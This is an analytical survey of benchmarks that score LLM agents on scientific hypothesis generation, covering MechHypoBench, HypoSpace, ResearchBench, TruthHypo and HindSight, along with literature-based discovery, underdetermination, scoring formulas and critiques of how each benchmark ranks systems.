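For MechHypoBench, Xie and colleagues combined real datasets with mechanisms from published papers. They collected 306 papers from 14 fields, each of which proposed, tested or revised a mechanism. People reviewed the claims, and an LLM helped turn them into a graph of processes and interactions. Numerical functions specify how strongly each part acts. Together, the graph and functions form a working version of the process the paper describes, but they don't reproduce the original experiment's numbers.

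Separately, they collected 200 scientific datasets from public repositories. People labeled the columns of each dataset with the four roles from the catalyst example, such as the factor under study and the system's history. These roles allow a mechanism to be paired with an unrelated dataset. The dataset supplies the conditions, with the gaps and groupings of the real measurements, and the mechanism is used to calculate the response under each condition. A program then adds noise. The finished benchmark has 300 tasks, built from 244 of the papers and 150 of the datasets.

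Finally, Xie and colleagues divide the generated observations into a public part, which the agent can analyze, and a hidden part, from which they draw the comparisons between pairs of conditions. The agent never sees either condition in a pair, although it may have seen the individual values in other combinations.

A task's difficulty depends on how many of ten comparisons a simple baseline gets wrong. The baseline predicts the direction of change in each comparison from how the response varies with each factor separately, ignoring interactions. A task is easy if the baseline gets one to three wrong and hard if it gets six to ten wrong, so the obvious trends in a hard task are misleading most of the time.

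Ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds rated the tasks from 0 to 5. After Xie and colleagues used their comments to rebuild 17 mechanisms that made too little scientific sense, the average ratings were between 4.54 and 4.97.

### Scoring a hypothesis by its consequences

Xie and colleagues use the name "interpreter" for the second LLM, which reads only the hypothesis and the descriptions of the comparisons and gives each direction of change a probability. Two formulas turn these probabilities into scores:

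$$\text{MCA} = \frac{k}{n}$$

$$\text{MCNLL} = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ is the number in which the interpreter rates the true direction most likely, and $p_i$ is the probability it gives the true direction in comparison $i$. MCA stands for mechanism consequence agreement, and MCNLL is the corresponding negative log-likelihood. MCNLL penalizes confident mistakes, and lower values are better.

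For example, suppose the hypothesis is that molecules block the catalyst's active sites, and there are two comparisons:

| Comparison | True change in rate | P(decrease) | P(no change) | P(increase) | Most likely direction correct? | Negative log of the true direction's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used surface instead of fresh | Decrease | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.22 |
| Pretreated catalyst instead of untreated | No change | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | No | 0.92 |

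MCA is 50% and MCNLL is 0.57. If the interpreter had given "no change" a probability of 0.05 in the second comparison, MCA would still be 50%, but MCNLL would rise to 1.61.

Listing several conflicting mechanisms should not help under this scoring, because the interpreter would have to divide its probability among them. HDR, by contrast, does not penalize long lists.

To see what the scores mean, Xie and colleagues ran four texts of known quality through the same interpreter. The parameterized reference describes the true mechanism with its equations and numbers. The qualitative reference describes it in words only. The empty control contains no hypothesis, and the shuffled control contains one that doesn't match the task. The table shows these beside the tested agents, run without skills (optional instruction files for scientific work).

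| Hypothesis from | MCA, easy | MCA, hard | MCNLL, easy | MCNLL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized reference | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| Qualitative reference | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.458 | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 64.6% | 49.3% | 0.925 | 1.385 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | 49.2% | 34.0% | 1.641 | 2.027 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 45.7% | 28.7% | 1.510 | 2.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.499 | 1.882 |
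| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex | 41.4% | 31.2% | 1.725 | 2.157 |
| GLM-5.2 in Codex | 40.9% | 28.7% | 1.657 | 2.046 |
| Shuffled control | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.916 | 3.146 |
| Empty control | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.935 | 2.002 |

The parameterized reference scores almost 100%, so the interpreter can work out the consequences when a text fully specifies them. The qualitative reference is a fairer target for agents that answer in words, and the best agent falls well short of it. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with skills, scoring 64.9% on easy tasks and 50.8% on hard ones, but it was still 32 points below the qualitative reference on the hard tasks.

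The ranking may partly reflect the choice of interpreter, because GPT-5.6 Terra comes from the same company and model generation as the winning agent, GPT-5.6 Sol. HypoBench contains evidence that this could matter. GPT-4o-mini predicted outcomes correctly 75.3% of the time from its own hypotheses, but only 64.7% to 66.1% of the time from those of the other three models. Those three models were right 74.9% to 78.0% of the time with their own hypotheses, so the hypotheses themselves were not poor. Rescoring MechHypoBench's answers with an interpreter from another company would show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead depends on the interpreter.

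### Why agents can score below a mismatched hypothesis

On the hard tasks, five of the six agents in the table have a lower MCA than the shuffled control. There are at least three reasons why analyzing the data can score worse than submitting a hypothesis about something else.

The shuffled control is harder to beat than it looks. The empty control scores about 17%, which suggests that an interpreter without a hypothesis usually predicts "no change", and that this is correct in about a sixth of comparisons. In the other five sixths, the response goes up or down. A definite but irrelevant mechanism will push the interpreter to predict one direction, and by luck it will be right in about half of these cases, or 42% of all comparisons. The shuffled control's actual score is close to that, at 38% to 40%. An agent that submits a vague hypothesis loses this advantage, because the interpreter falls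 back on "no change". This explanation is inferred from the scores, but the MCNLL results fit it. All the agents beat the shuffled control by a wide margin on MCNLL, because the shuffled hypotheses lead to confident mistakes.

Missing answers also lower the agents' scores. Depending on the configuration, agents gave valid answers to between 214 and 289 of the 300 tasks, and Xie and colleagues gave each missing answer the empty control's result. Suppose an agent that scored 28.7% on the hard tasks had the most missing answers, 86. If these were spread evenly across easy and hard tasks, its valid answers on the hard tasks would average about 33.5%. If all 86 were on hard tasks, the average would be about 39.6%, almost exactly the shuffled control's score. Missing answers therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

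The last reason is that Xie and colleagues chose as hard tasks those where the simple baseline gets at least six comparisons in ten wrong. An agent that presents the obvious trends as a mechanism would tend to make the same mistakes and score 40% or less. A mismatched hypothesis is unrelated to the data, so it would not tend to repeat those mistakes. This explanation also fits the easy tasks, where the obvious trends are mostly right and every agent in the table beat the shuffled control.

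An interpreter that always gave each direction a probability of one third would have an MCNLL of log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. Lower scores are better, and no agent scored below this on the hard tasks. Even GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.385, or 1.323 with skills. So on average, an even split would have given the true direction more probability than the agents' hypotheses did, although missing answers account for part of the gap.

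### What changed the scores

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.8 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex on easy tasks (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 13.3) and 2.8 points higher on hard tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 4.8 points higher in Claude Code on easy tasks but no higher on hard ones, and with skills it did about equally well in both harnesses. Claude Code made more tool calls in all of these comparisons and took longer with DeepSeek, so some of the benefit may come from doing more analysis. Anyone comparing two models from this table should check that they ran in the same harness.

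Software designed for scientific discovery did not do better than a general agent. Xie and colleagues also ran AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it scored 59.2% on easy tasks and 43.8% on hard ones. On a subset of 40 tasks, AutoDiscovery, which searches for surprising findings, scored 27.5% and 27.1% with the same model, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 47.1% and 35.8%.

Xie and colleagues also tested where the difficulty lies by giving two agents a summary of how the response varied across conditions in the public data. The summary contained no new observations, but it raised MCA by 10 points for both agents. Telling them to keep structured notes on their own findings raised it by only about 2 points. The agents had apparently overlooked useful evidence in the data, which notes on their own findings could not supply. Even with the summaries, they scored below the qualitative reference,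 so they also had trouble turning the evidence into a mechanism. These two problems would be difficult to separate without knowing the true mechanism.

### The objection that invented rules are too simple

One objection to this kind of scoring is that people chose the rules, and nature is more complicated. HypoBench's artificial rules, for example, are weighted sums or short decision trees. A system could become very good at finding such rules and still be useless to a chemist.

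Liu and colleagues reply that their artificial tasks diagnose specific weaknesses, such as sensitivity to noise, that nobody can measure precisely without a known answer. They say the scores do not directly predict performance on real discovery. Xie and colleagues come closer to meeting the objection because they take their mechanisms from published research and their conditions from real datasets.

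Both replies have merit, but much of the objection still holds. MechHypoBench uses mechanisms that scientists have already thought of, simplified into a graph with four roles. It includes only comparisons where the true direction is stable and the data offer enough support, which leaves out the ambiguous cases that scientists often face. In real research, the variable that matters may not be in the dataset.

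A system that does poorly on the simple rules in these benchmarks could still propose good hypotheses about more complicated rules in a field where it has strong background knowledge. Scientists rely on background knowledge, and these benchmarks deliberately make it less useful. MechHypoBench replaces the original technical terms, and HypoBench's inverted rules contradict the models' prior knowledge.

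HypoBench allows a small test of the objection because it contains both real and artificial tasks. With HypoGeniC, Qwen was the best of the four models on the real tasks, with 77.8% accuracy on data from new sources, compared with 72.3% for the next best model. On the artificial tasks it had the lowest HDR, 0.41, though the best was only 0.46. The comparison between methods was more consistent, as HypoGeniC beat two simpler data-driven methods with every model on both kinds of task. This is weak evidence, given only four models and such small differences in HDR, but it suggests that artificial tasks are more useful for choosing a method than for choosing a model.

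Finally, the data may also fit rules other than the one that generated them. If every customer in a Shoe Sales sample happened to wear a hat that matched their shirt, "the shoes match the hat" would fit as well as the true rule. HDR would score that answer zero for the shirt feature, even though no system could use that sample to tell the two rules apart. MechHypoBench is more lenient, because a rival mechanism gets full marks if it implies the same changes in the hidden comparisons. But neither benchmark gives a system credit for noticing that both explanations are possible, which is the ability HypoSpace was built to measure.

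## Scoring when several hypotheses fit the evidence

Suppose gene *a* switches on gene *b*, and *b* switches on gene *c*. Disabling *a* then turns off both *b* and *c*, which could make it look as though *a* acts on *c* directly, when it may act only through *b*. Bošnački, Odenbrett and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient reconstruction of biological networks via transitive reduction*, use this example to explain why such experiments tend to suggest direct links that don't exist.

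A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects directly. The table compares two graphs of the three genes.

| Gene the biologist disables | What changes if *a* acts on *c* only through *b* | What changes if *a* also acts on *c* directly |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* and *c* | *b* and *c* |
| *b* | *c* | *c* |
| *c* | Nothing | Nothing |

Both graphs predict the same results, so these experiments can't show which one is right. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes transient underdetermination, which lasts only until better evidence arrives, from the permanent kind, which no possible evidence could remove. The gene example is transient because the biologist could disable *a* while supplying the product of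 *b* artificially. If *c* still changed, there would have to be a direct link from *a* to *c*.

Biologists sometimes choose between hypotheses by convention, deleting any direct link that an indirect path can explain. Bošnački and colleagues point out that this is a mistake for feed-forward loops, in which one gene acts on another both directly and through a third. Such loops occur in many organisms. A benchmark that used the simpler graph as its reference would likewise reject the loop even though the data don't rule it out.

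### The argument against a single correct answer

Zhong and colleagues object to scoring by agreement with a reference because it underestimates plausible hypotheses that the reference leaves out. Their objection amounts to this argument:

1. The evidence supplied to the system fits several hypotheses.
2. The reference is only one of them.
3. So a score for matching the reference undercounts valid answers.

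The undercount can be large. If ten hypotheses fit the evidence and a system picks one of them at random each time, it will score about 10% against a single reference, even though every hypothesis it proposes fits the evidence.

Whether several hypotheses fit depends on which data the benchmark's makers supply. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) restates a result by Eberhardt and colleagues that experiments on all but one of the variables are enough to identify the causal graph, if there are no hidden variables and no bias in which cases enter the dataset. For three genes, that means two experiments. The table above covers three experiments but can't separate two graphs, because it records only whether each gene changed, while the theorem assumes full statistical data. If the biologist varied *a* and measured all three genes in many cells,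 *c* would still follow *a* among cells with the same level of *b* only if *a* and *c* were directly linked.

Experiments that change several variables at once are even more efficient. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012) gives a formula showing that three such experiments are enough to identify the causal relations among six variables. So some of the underdetermination in a benchmark may come from coarse data that a scientist could easily improve. Listing the rival hypotheses would still be useful, mainly for choosing the next experiment.

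Hypotheses that fit the data equally well may also differ in how well other knowledge supports them. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can have different degrees of support, for example because only one of them follows from a more general theory that is well supported. A chemist may therefore have good reason to prefer one explanation of why a catalyst is losing activity, even if two explanations fit the measurements.

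The reference is hardest to treat as just one valid answer among several when the benchmark's makers generated the data, because it is then the true answer and seems to deserve special credit. Even then, if a rival fits the data equally well, as in the Shoe Sales sample where every hat matched the shirt, a system can pick out the true rule only by luck or by sharing the makers' preferences. When the reference comes from a published paper, it may rest on an experiment that the system never saw, so a rival could be a sound inference from the evidence supplied and still be false.

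If both premises hold, scoring against published references probably distorts the ranking of systems. The ranking could stay the same if every system lost credit for the same share of its valid answers, but a system that favors conventional explanations will probably match the references more often than one that proposes equally valid but unusual ones.

Answers outside the reference may still be wrong, so a benchmark needs another way to check them. OpenHypBench tests each proposal separately. In *Searching for What Matters*, a program intervenes on the hidden model that generated the data and measures how the outcome changes, using 60,000 simulated pairs. A proposal that passes counts as correct even if the benchmark's makers never planted it. The best system recovered 51% of the 351 planted mechanisms, and 47% of its proposals passed. The recovery rate still depends on the makers' list,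 so a valid discovery outside the list cannot raise it.

### Listing every valid answer

HypoSpace takes a different approach. Chen and colleagues use problems small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. There are three families of tasks:

| Family | What the system sees | What it proposes | When the proposal is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | Which variables respond when an experimenter disturbs one of them | A graph of causes and effects | It reproduces every observed response |
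| 3D structures | A grid of blocks, viewed from above | The full arrangement of blocks | It matches the view, and no block floats |
| Boolean genetics | Whether each parent has a trait, and whether the offspring does | A logical formula, such as "the mother has it and the father does not" | It gives the right result for every observed case |

Each family has a finite number of possible hypotheses because Chen and colleagues limit the number of variables, the height of the structures and the length of the formulas. A program checks which candidates fit the observations, so no LLM judge is needed.

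The lists of valid hypotheses grow quickly with the size of the problem. In a causal chain of three variables, one shortcut is optional, which gives the two graphs in the gene example. A chain of four variables has three optional shortcuts and 2³ = 8 valid graphs, and a chain of six has ten optional shortcuts and 1,024 valid graphs. In the 3D tasks, if the view from above shows three occupied squares and each stack can be one to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures, the number in the hardest of the original 3D tasks.

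Three metrics describe a system's proposals:

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{V}{N}, \qquad \text{Uniqueness} = \frac{U}{N}, \qquad \text{Recovery} = \frac{R}{M}$$

Here $N$ is the number of proposals, $V$ is the number that fit the observations, and $U$ is the number that differ from every earlier proposal. $R$ is the number that do both, and $M$ is the number of hypotheses on the complete list. Recovery measures coverage.

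Suppose a system makes eight proposals for the chain of four variables. Six fit the observations, but two of those repeat earlier ones. The other two are wrong and differ from each other. Validity is 6/8, or 75%. Uniqueness is also 6/8, because wrong proposals count if they are new. Recovery is 4/8, or 50%, because only four proposals are both valid and new.

In most tests, Chen and colleagues allowed as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses, so a system could reach full recovery only if every proposal was a different valid hypothesis. The table shows average recovery at the three difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest.

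| Model | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% / 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 100% / 98.8% | 100% / 72.3% / 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 100% / 95.1% | 100% / 72.3% / 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 100% / 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% / 99.8% | 89.3% / 50.8% / 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2% / 92.5% / 79.5% | 96.3% / 98.9% / 85.2% | 82.9% / 53.9% / 36.0% |
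| Claude Opus 4 | 77.5% / 65.4% / 51.1% | 100% / 78.1% / 48.7% | 69.9% / 48.4% / 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% / 38.3% / 6.7% | 59.3% / 30.7% / 14.3% | 38.1% / 27.3% / 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0% / 17.6% / 2.3% | 18.5% / 8.9% / 6.0% | 29.0% / 14.9% / 11.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best of them had already almost solved the causal and 3D tasks. To find their limits, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a causal problem with 160 valid graphs and a 3D problem with 125 valid structures. Every proposal was valid, so all three models would have scored 100% on a metric that checked only validity. But they found between 57.7% and 72.4% of the valid graphs and between 64.8% and 79.2% of the valid structures.

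### Why valid answers can cover so little

Chen and colleagues explain the gap between validity and recovery with a bound on the number of different valid hypotheses that a system should find if it keeps returning to a few favorites. Suppose a system draws $N$ hypotheses at random, each draw independent of the others, and $K$ favorites together have probability $\alpha$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C_N] \leq K + N(1 - \alpha)$$

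where $\mathbb{E}[C_N]$ is the expected number of different valid hypotheses among the draws. The favorites can add at most $K$. Each draw has a probability of $1 - \alpha$ of landing outside the favorites, so the other hypotheses can add at most $N(1 - \alpha)$ on average.

Suppose 100 hypotheses are valid and a model puts 95% of its probability on five of them and the rest on the other 95. In 100 draws, the expected number of distinct hypotheses it finds is at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10, so expected recovery is at most 10% even though every draw is valid. Recovery improves slowly with more draws. If the other 95 hypotheses are equally likely, the model needs about 1,300 draws for an even chance of finding a given one.

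A system choosing uniformly at random would find about 63 of the 100 hypotheses in 100 independent draws, because some draws would repeat earlier ones. The figure is also about 63% for the larger causal and 3D problems. Five of the six scores on those problems were higher, so the models were not just repeating a handful of answers. They still scored well below a program that lists the possibilities in order.

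The bound doesn't fully describe the experiments. Chen and colleagues call the samples independent, but their procedure shows the model its earlier proposals, which it can try to avoid. On the hardest Boolean tasks, tripling the number of proposals lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery by 9.9 points, to 37.3%. With independent draws, extra proposals could not lower expected recovery, so either the longer history made the model perform worse or the drop was partly chance. Invalid proposals, as well as repeated ones, limited GPT-5's recovery on these tasks, where only 65.1% of its proposals were valid.

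Training may be one reason that models favor some valid hypotheses over others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. The usual method strengthens each answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so a slightly more common answer becomes even more common, even when all the answers earn the same reward. The paper corrects for this by dividing each answer's reward by its frequency in a group of samples. On HypoSpace tasks, recovery rose from 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for 3D structures and from 9.5% to 60.7% for Boolean genetics.

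*MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with a method that rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. Accuracy was nearly perfect in several 3D settings, but two of the three models recovered only about 9% of the valid structures. Dianbo Liu co-wrote both papers and HypoSpace, so this evidence comes largely from one research group.

### What coverage leaves out

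Chen and colleagues say that HypoSpace does not evaluate real scientific discovery. Recovery requires a complete list of valid hypotheses, which a scientist facing a new phenomenon does not have. Even in large artificial problems, the number of possible outcomes is usually unknown in advance, according to *MIPS* (2026), which proposes another way to train models for variety. John Stuart Mill went further in the nineteenth century, arguing that besides the rival explanations people have thought of, there are probably many that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Zhong and colleagues need no list because they have an LLM judge rate the breadth of a set of hypotheses, but this is less certain than an exact count.

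Recovery also gives every valid hypothesis equal weight. On the hardest Boolean tasks, none of the seven models found any of the valid formulas with four or five logical operators, although GPT-5 found 68% of the simpler ones. Chen and colleagues regard this as a bias toward simplicity that limits exploration. But scientists also usually try simple explanations first, and a chemist with time for three experiments might benefit more from the three simplest hypotheses than from a complete list of forty.

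Some of the Boolean hypotheses are also impossible to tell apart by experiment. With two parents who each either have the trait or don't, there are four possible cases and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for the offspring. A single observation rules out half of them. Chen and colleagues describe a problem with one observation and 40 valid formulas, so these formulas can express at most eight different rules. The scoring program merges formulas that differ in simple ways, such as the order of the terms, but it doesn't merge all formulas that always give the same result. Different formulas could stand for different biological mechanisms, but in terms of predictions about offspring, a low score on the Boolean problems may partly mean that a model failed to write the same rule in several ways.

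To connect the benchmark to real science, Chen and colleagues used published data on whether yeast survived when researchers disabled each of six genes alone and seven different pairs of them. A program listed the logical rules consistent with these results. The list shrank as they added measurements of pairs, and it shrank most when they added a pair whose combined loss killed the yeast. This shows that several hypotheses can fit real data, and that one well-chosen experiment can rule out many of them.

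The yeast results are weaker evidence about coverage. Chen and colleagues write that more than 100 hypotheses fit the observations and that models repeat themselves as they do on the artificial tasks. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every hypothesis on the list, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 85.7%. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 produced no valid hypotheses, which is a failure of accuracy, not variety. All the reported percentages are multiples of one seventh, so the final list probably had only seven entries, and the figure of 100 may come from an earlier stage with fewer measurements.

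The yeast list was also complete only within the limits that Chen and colleagues set. They classified growth as either viable or lethal and allowed only logical rules. Their test could not represent the testable hypothesis that losing one gene slows growth by a third and losing a second slows it further.

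## Scoring against the published literature

HypoSpace can list every valid hypothesis because its problems are small and artificial. For real phenomena, benchmark makers usually take their answers from published papers. Some ask a system to rediscover a hypothesis that scientists have already published. Others use a time split, giving the system only material from before a cutoff date and checking whether later papers contain what it proposed. Both methods are older than LLMs and grew out of research on a hypothesis about fish oil.

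### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in whom cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a search tool for biomedical researchers, retraces his reasoning. A few reports described unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells in Raynaud's patients. Other reports, which did not mention Raynaud's, said that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. According to *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025), no study had connected the two, and clinical research later confirmed the hypothesis.

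Swanson's method became the model for the field of literature-based discovery. If some papers link A to B, and others link B to C, but none links A to C, then a link between A and C is a candidate hypothesis. In Swanson's example, A is fish oil, B is blood thickness and C is Raynaud's disease. In closed discovery, a program receives A and C and looks for the B that connects them. In open discovery, it receives only A or only C and has to find the other two.

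Early researchers almost always tested their programs by replicating Swanson's own findings, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out. The test is easier when the program receives more of the answer. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) reran the closed version on article titles and found only 27 terms common to both sets of titles, including "blood viscosity". The open version is much harder. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's disease and ranked everything that shared connections with it. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of their strength.

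Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, analyzed 176 papers and found that replicating known discoveries was still the most common test. They object that developers know the answer in advance and can adjust a program until it finds that answer. The Arrowsmith program reproduced some known discoveries but missed the link between the hormone somatomedin C and the amino acid arginine. Replication also doesn't test the rest of a program's list, so two programs that both find fish oil look equally good even if most of what one of them lists is nonsense.

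In time-sliced evaluation, the evaluator chooses a cutoff date and lets the program read only earlier papers. The answer key is the set of term pairs that first appear together in papers after that date. The evaluator doesn't need to know the answers in advance, so they can repeat the test for many starting terms (one group used 100) and score the program's whole list of predictions each time.

Counting two terms as connected because they appear in the same paper makes the answer key weaker. The paper may have found no connection between them, as in a trial of a drug that didn't work. This scoring also counts a correct proposal as a mistake if nobody has investigated it. The tests built for LLMs have better ways of recognizing a match, but they still have the second problem.

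### ResearchBench and the three steps of rediscovery

ResearchBench tests rediscovery with modern papers. Its makers, Liu and colleagues (not the group behind HypoBench), assume that most hypotheses combine a research background with a few pieces of outside knowledge, which they call inspirations:

$$h = f(b, i_1, \dots, i_k)$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis, $b$ is the background and $i_1$ to $i_k$ are the inspirations. In their example, the background is the problem of adjusting a model with several layers to fit data, the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus, and the hypothesis is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Strictly speaking, backpropagation is a research idea. Some of the benchmark's papers also propose research ideas rather than hypotheses, including one that presents a design for a film that absorbs terahertz radiation.

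Liu and colleagues split the discovery task into three sub-tasks and call them a sufficient set, meaning that a system that solved all three perfectly would also solve the whole task perfectly. The table shows the results from the 2026 version.

| Sub-task | What the model receives | What the score measures | Best score | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspiration retrieval | The research question and about 75 candidate papers | The share of true inspirations among the model's three choices | GPT-4o, 45.7% | 4% |
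| Hypothesis composition | The question, the background and the true inspirations | Overlap with the key points of the published hypothesis | Qwen Plus, 57.5% | Not defined |
| Hypothesis ranking | The published hypothesis paired with each of 15 rivals | How often the model prefers the published one | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 81.6% | 50% |

GPT-4o's retrieval score is more than eleven times the score expected from random choice, even though a third of the wrong candidates were closely related to the source paper. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 retrieval errors. In 56, the model had judged relevance by the overlap of titles or abstracts, and in 23 it had missed a useful paper from another discipline that used different terms. Swanson's discovery depended on this kind of connection between disciplines.

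For composition, an LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the best model, Qwen Plus, averaged about 2.9. A published hypothesis usually has three key points, and an answer that uses two of them in nearly the same way scores 3. So Qwen Plus, given all the ingredients, typically recovered a bit more than half of the idea.

The ranking results are much more uneven. DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.0%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o came third with 59.6% and seven of the eleven models did worse than chance. Many models favored whichever hypothesis came first. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of each pair, Llama-3.1-8B picked a different hypothesis 92% of the time. In a sample of ranking errors, 83% came from the order of the pair. Another 11% were cases of underdetermination, where both hypotheses were reasonable and preferring the unpublished one may not have been an error. The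 models all date from 2024, and current ones may score much higher.

The claim of sufficiency covers only perfect retrieval from the entire literature, whereas the benchmark tests retrieval from 75 papers that are certain to include the right ones. The composition test also supplies the true inspirations, so a score of 57.5% doesn't show how well a model would do with the inspirations it found itself, more than half of which may be wrong or missing. Testing the three steps in sequence would show this, and it would be closer to what a scientist needs.

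### TruthHypo and biomedical relations

TruthHypo gives a system two biomedical entities, such as a chemical and a gene, and tests whether it can identify how they are related, which avoids the problem of judging free text. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* takes the reference answers from PubTator 3.0, a database of relations that software has extracted from biomedical papers.

The benchmark lets systems consult relations and papers from before 2023, then tests them on relations from papers published from 2024 onward. For reliability, it uses only those newer relations that several articles reported, and it excludes any pair of entities that the older papers had already linked. A third of the 2,024 test items are pairs with no recorded relation. For a chemical and a gene, the possible answers are a positive correlation, a negative correlation and no relation.

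GPT-4o gave the right answer 61.8% of the time from memory alone, and 67.0% when it also received relevant papers and chains of known relations. With the extra material, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.6%. A program that always gave the most common answer for each type of pair would be right 41% of the time, so the smaller model had learned almost nothing useful about which relations would hold.

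The benchmark also reports an F1 score for the simpler question of whether a relation exists. F1 combines precision, the share of proposed links that are real, with recall, the share of real links that the system proposes. Since two thirds of the pairs are related, a program that always answered "related" would have a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.80$$

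Llama-3.1-8B scored between 79% and 80% on all three types of pair from memory, which is what that trivial program would get. GPT-4o scored between 72% and 81% from memory, and between 83% and 90% with the extra material. GPT-4o did improve, but the F1 scores overstate how well it performed.

The "no relation" items are also flawed, because the label only means that the database contains no direct relation between two entities, and nobody may have checked for one. A system that correctly predicts an undiscovered link therefore loses points. This is a problem for a benchmark of discovery, although most random pairs probably are unrelated.

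*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* also tests a way to pick the hypotheses most likely to be true. A program breaks the system's reasoning into claims and measures what share the older literature supports. When GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers with all the extra material and the program chose the best-supported one, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 63.4%. In a separate study of 54 pairs of free-text hypotheses, experts preferred the better-supported one 59% of the time. The filter helps a little, but it is bound to favor hypotheses close to what people already know.

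### HindSight and the score of a later paper

TruthHypo works only for answers that fit a fixed list of relations. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) applies a time split to free-text ideas. It sets the cutoff at June 2023 and uses 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from the following 30 months. An idea scores well if it resembles a later paper that became influential.

To find matches, an embedding model turns each idea and each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. HindSight takes the 20 papers most similar to the idea and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Each paper $p$ that remains has an impact score:

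$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p), \qquad \hat{c}(p) = \frac{c(p) - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}$$

Here $c(p)$ is the paper's citation count, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest counts in the collection, and $v(p)$ is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading AI conferences and 0 otherwise. The idea's score is the highest $h(p)$ among its matches, or 0 if there are none.

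Suppose citations in the collection range from 0 to 5,000 and an idea has three similar papers:

| Paper | Similarity | Citations | Leading conference? | Impact | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.975 | 50 | Yes | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 = 0.406 | Yes |
| B | 0.965 | 1,000 | No | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.120 | Yes |
| C | 0.955 | 5,000 | Yes | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 = 1.000 | No |

The idea scores 0.406. Paper A scores higher than paper B, despite having one-twentieth as many citations, because the conference bonus is so large. The idea would have received a perfect score if paper C's similarity had been 0.005 higher.

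Jiang used HindSight to compare two systems that ran the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. One read a starting paper and looked up related work before proposing an idea, while the other received only a topic name. Each produced 100 ideas. An LLM judge rated the two systems almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. On HindSight, the system that read papers averaged 0.297 and the other averaged 0.119.

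For ideas from the system that read papers, the judge's novelty ratings had a correlation of -0.29 with the HindSight scores. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The data fit that explanation, but accurate novelty ratings should also correlate negatively with HindSight scores, because the scores reward resemblance to work published in the next 30 months and unusual ideas are less likely to resemble it. The correlation is also weak, and for the other system it was smaller (-0.14) and could have been due to chance.

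Most of the gap between the systems comes from how often their ideas matched anything. The system that read papers had at least one match for 81% of its ideas, compared with 42% for the other. An idea without a match scores 0, so dividing each system's average score by its match rate gives the average score of its matched ideas, which is 0.37 for the system that read papers and 0.28 for the other. The system that read papers therefore had matches about 1.9 times as often, and its matched ideas scored about 1.3 times as high.

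Citations may have little effect on the score either. The median score of the system that read papers was 0.403, almost exactly the size of the conference bonus. Without the bonus, a paper would need about two thirds as many citations as the most-cited paper in the collection to reach that score. A typical score probably reflects little more than whether a similar paper was accepted at a leading conference.

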